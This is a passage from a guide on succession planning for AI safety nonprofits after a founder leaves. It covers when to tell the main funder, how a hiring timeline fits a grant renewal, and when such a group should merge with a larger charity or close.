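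The timetable works best for an insider. An outsider who has to give three months' notice couldn't start until month seven. The board would then either ask the founder to stay in charge a little longer or appoint the deputy as interim leader. The new person would still meet the funder in month four, before starting work. If no candidate is good enough, the board should tell the funder in month three and name an interim leader.

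If a founder who plans to leave tells no one until the grant is secured, the funder could reasonably feel deceived, and the successor would depend on that funder for the next renewal. The successor might also inherit two or three years of funding restricted to the founder's plans. Telling the funder early risks a cut or delay to the grant, but the board would have several months to respond.

Month five is the riskiest point because a new chief executive could face a late grant renewal within weeks of taking over. Because the board set a closing date in month one, the successor would already know how long the organisation can wait for the money and wouldn't have to argue about it while learning the job.

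### When to merge or close

There is little evidence on when an AI safety group should give up its independence after losing a leader. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many organisations collapse quickly, but it bases this on an impression rather than a count. A board could start by asking whether it would set up the organisation today, with the same staff and money but without the founder.

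If it wouldn't, closing is probably the better choice, as it may be for a theory group that loses the founder whose idea it was pursuing. Closing also makes sense if the search has failed and the only internal candidate would take the job out of duty, or if the main funder won't support anyone the board can find. Staying open would use up the money for severance and keep good researchers from moving to better projects.

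A merger suits an organisation that lacks a leader but whose work is still worth doing. A training programme with capable staff and steady demand could join a larger charity that already has managers, accountants and a board. The programme would gain stability but lose its independence, and the charity might later cut it to save money. Researchers who had joined a small group for its freedom might leave.

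A full merger usually means taking on the other organisation's debts, leases and legal risks, so the larger charity may prefer to hire the team and take over its projects. Donors may have to agree before their restricted grants can move. The old organisation then pays its bills and closes. The whole process can take months, even when everybody is willing.

In the timetable above, the board should sound out possible partners by the end of month three if the search is going badly. At that point it can still offer a working team, an application under review and enough money to pay for the move. If it waits until the main grant has fallen through, the best researchers may already have accepted other jobs.
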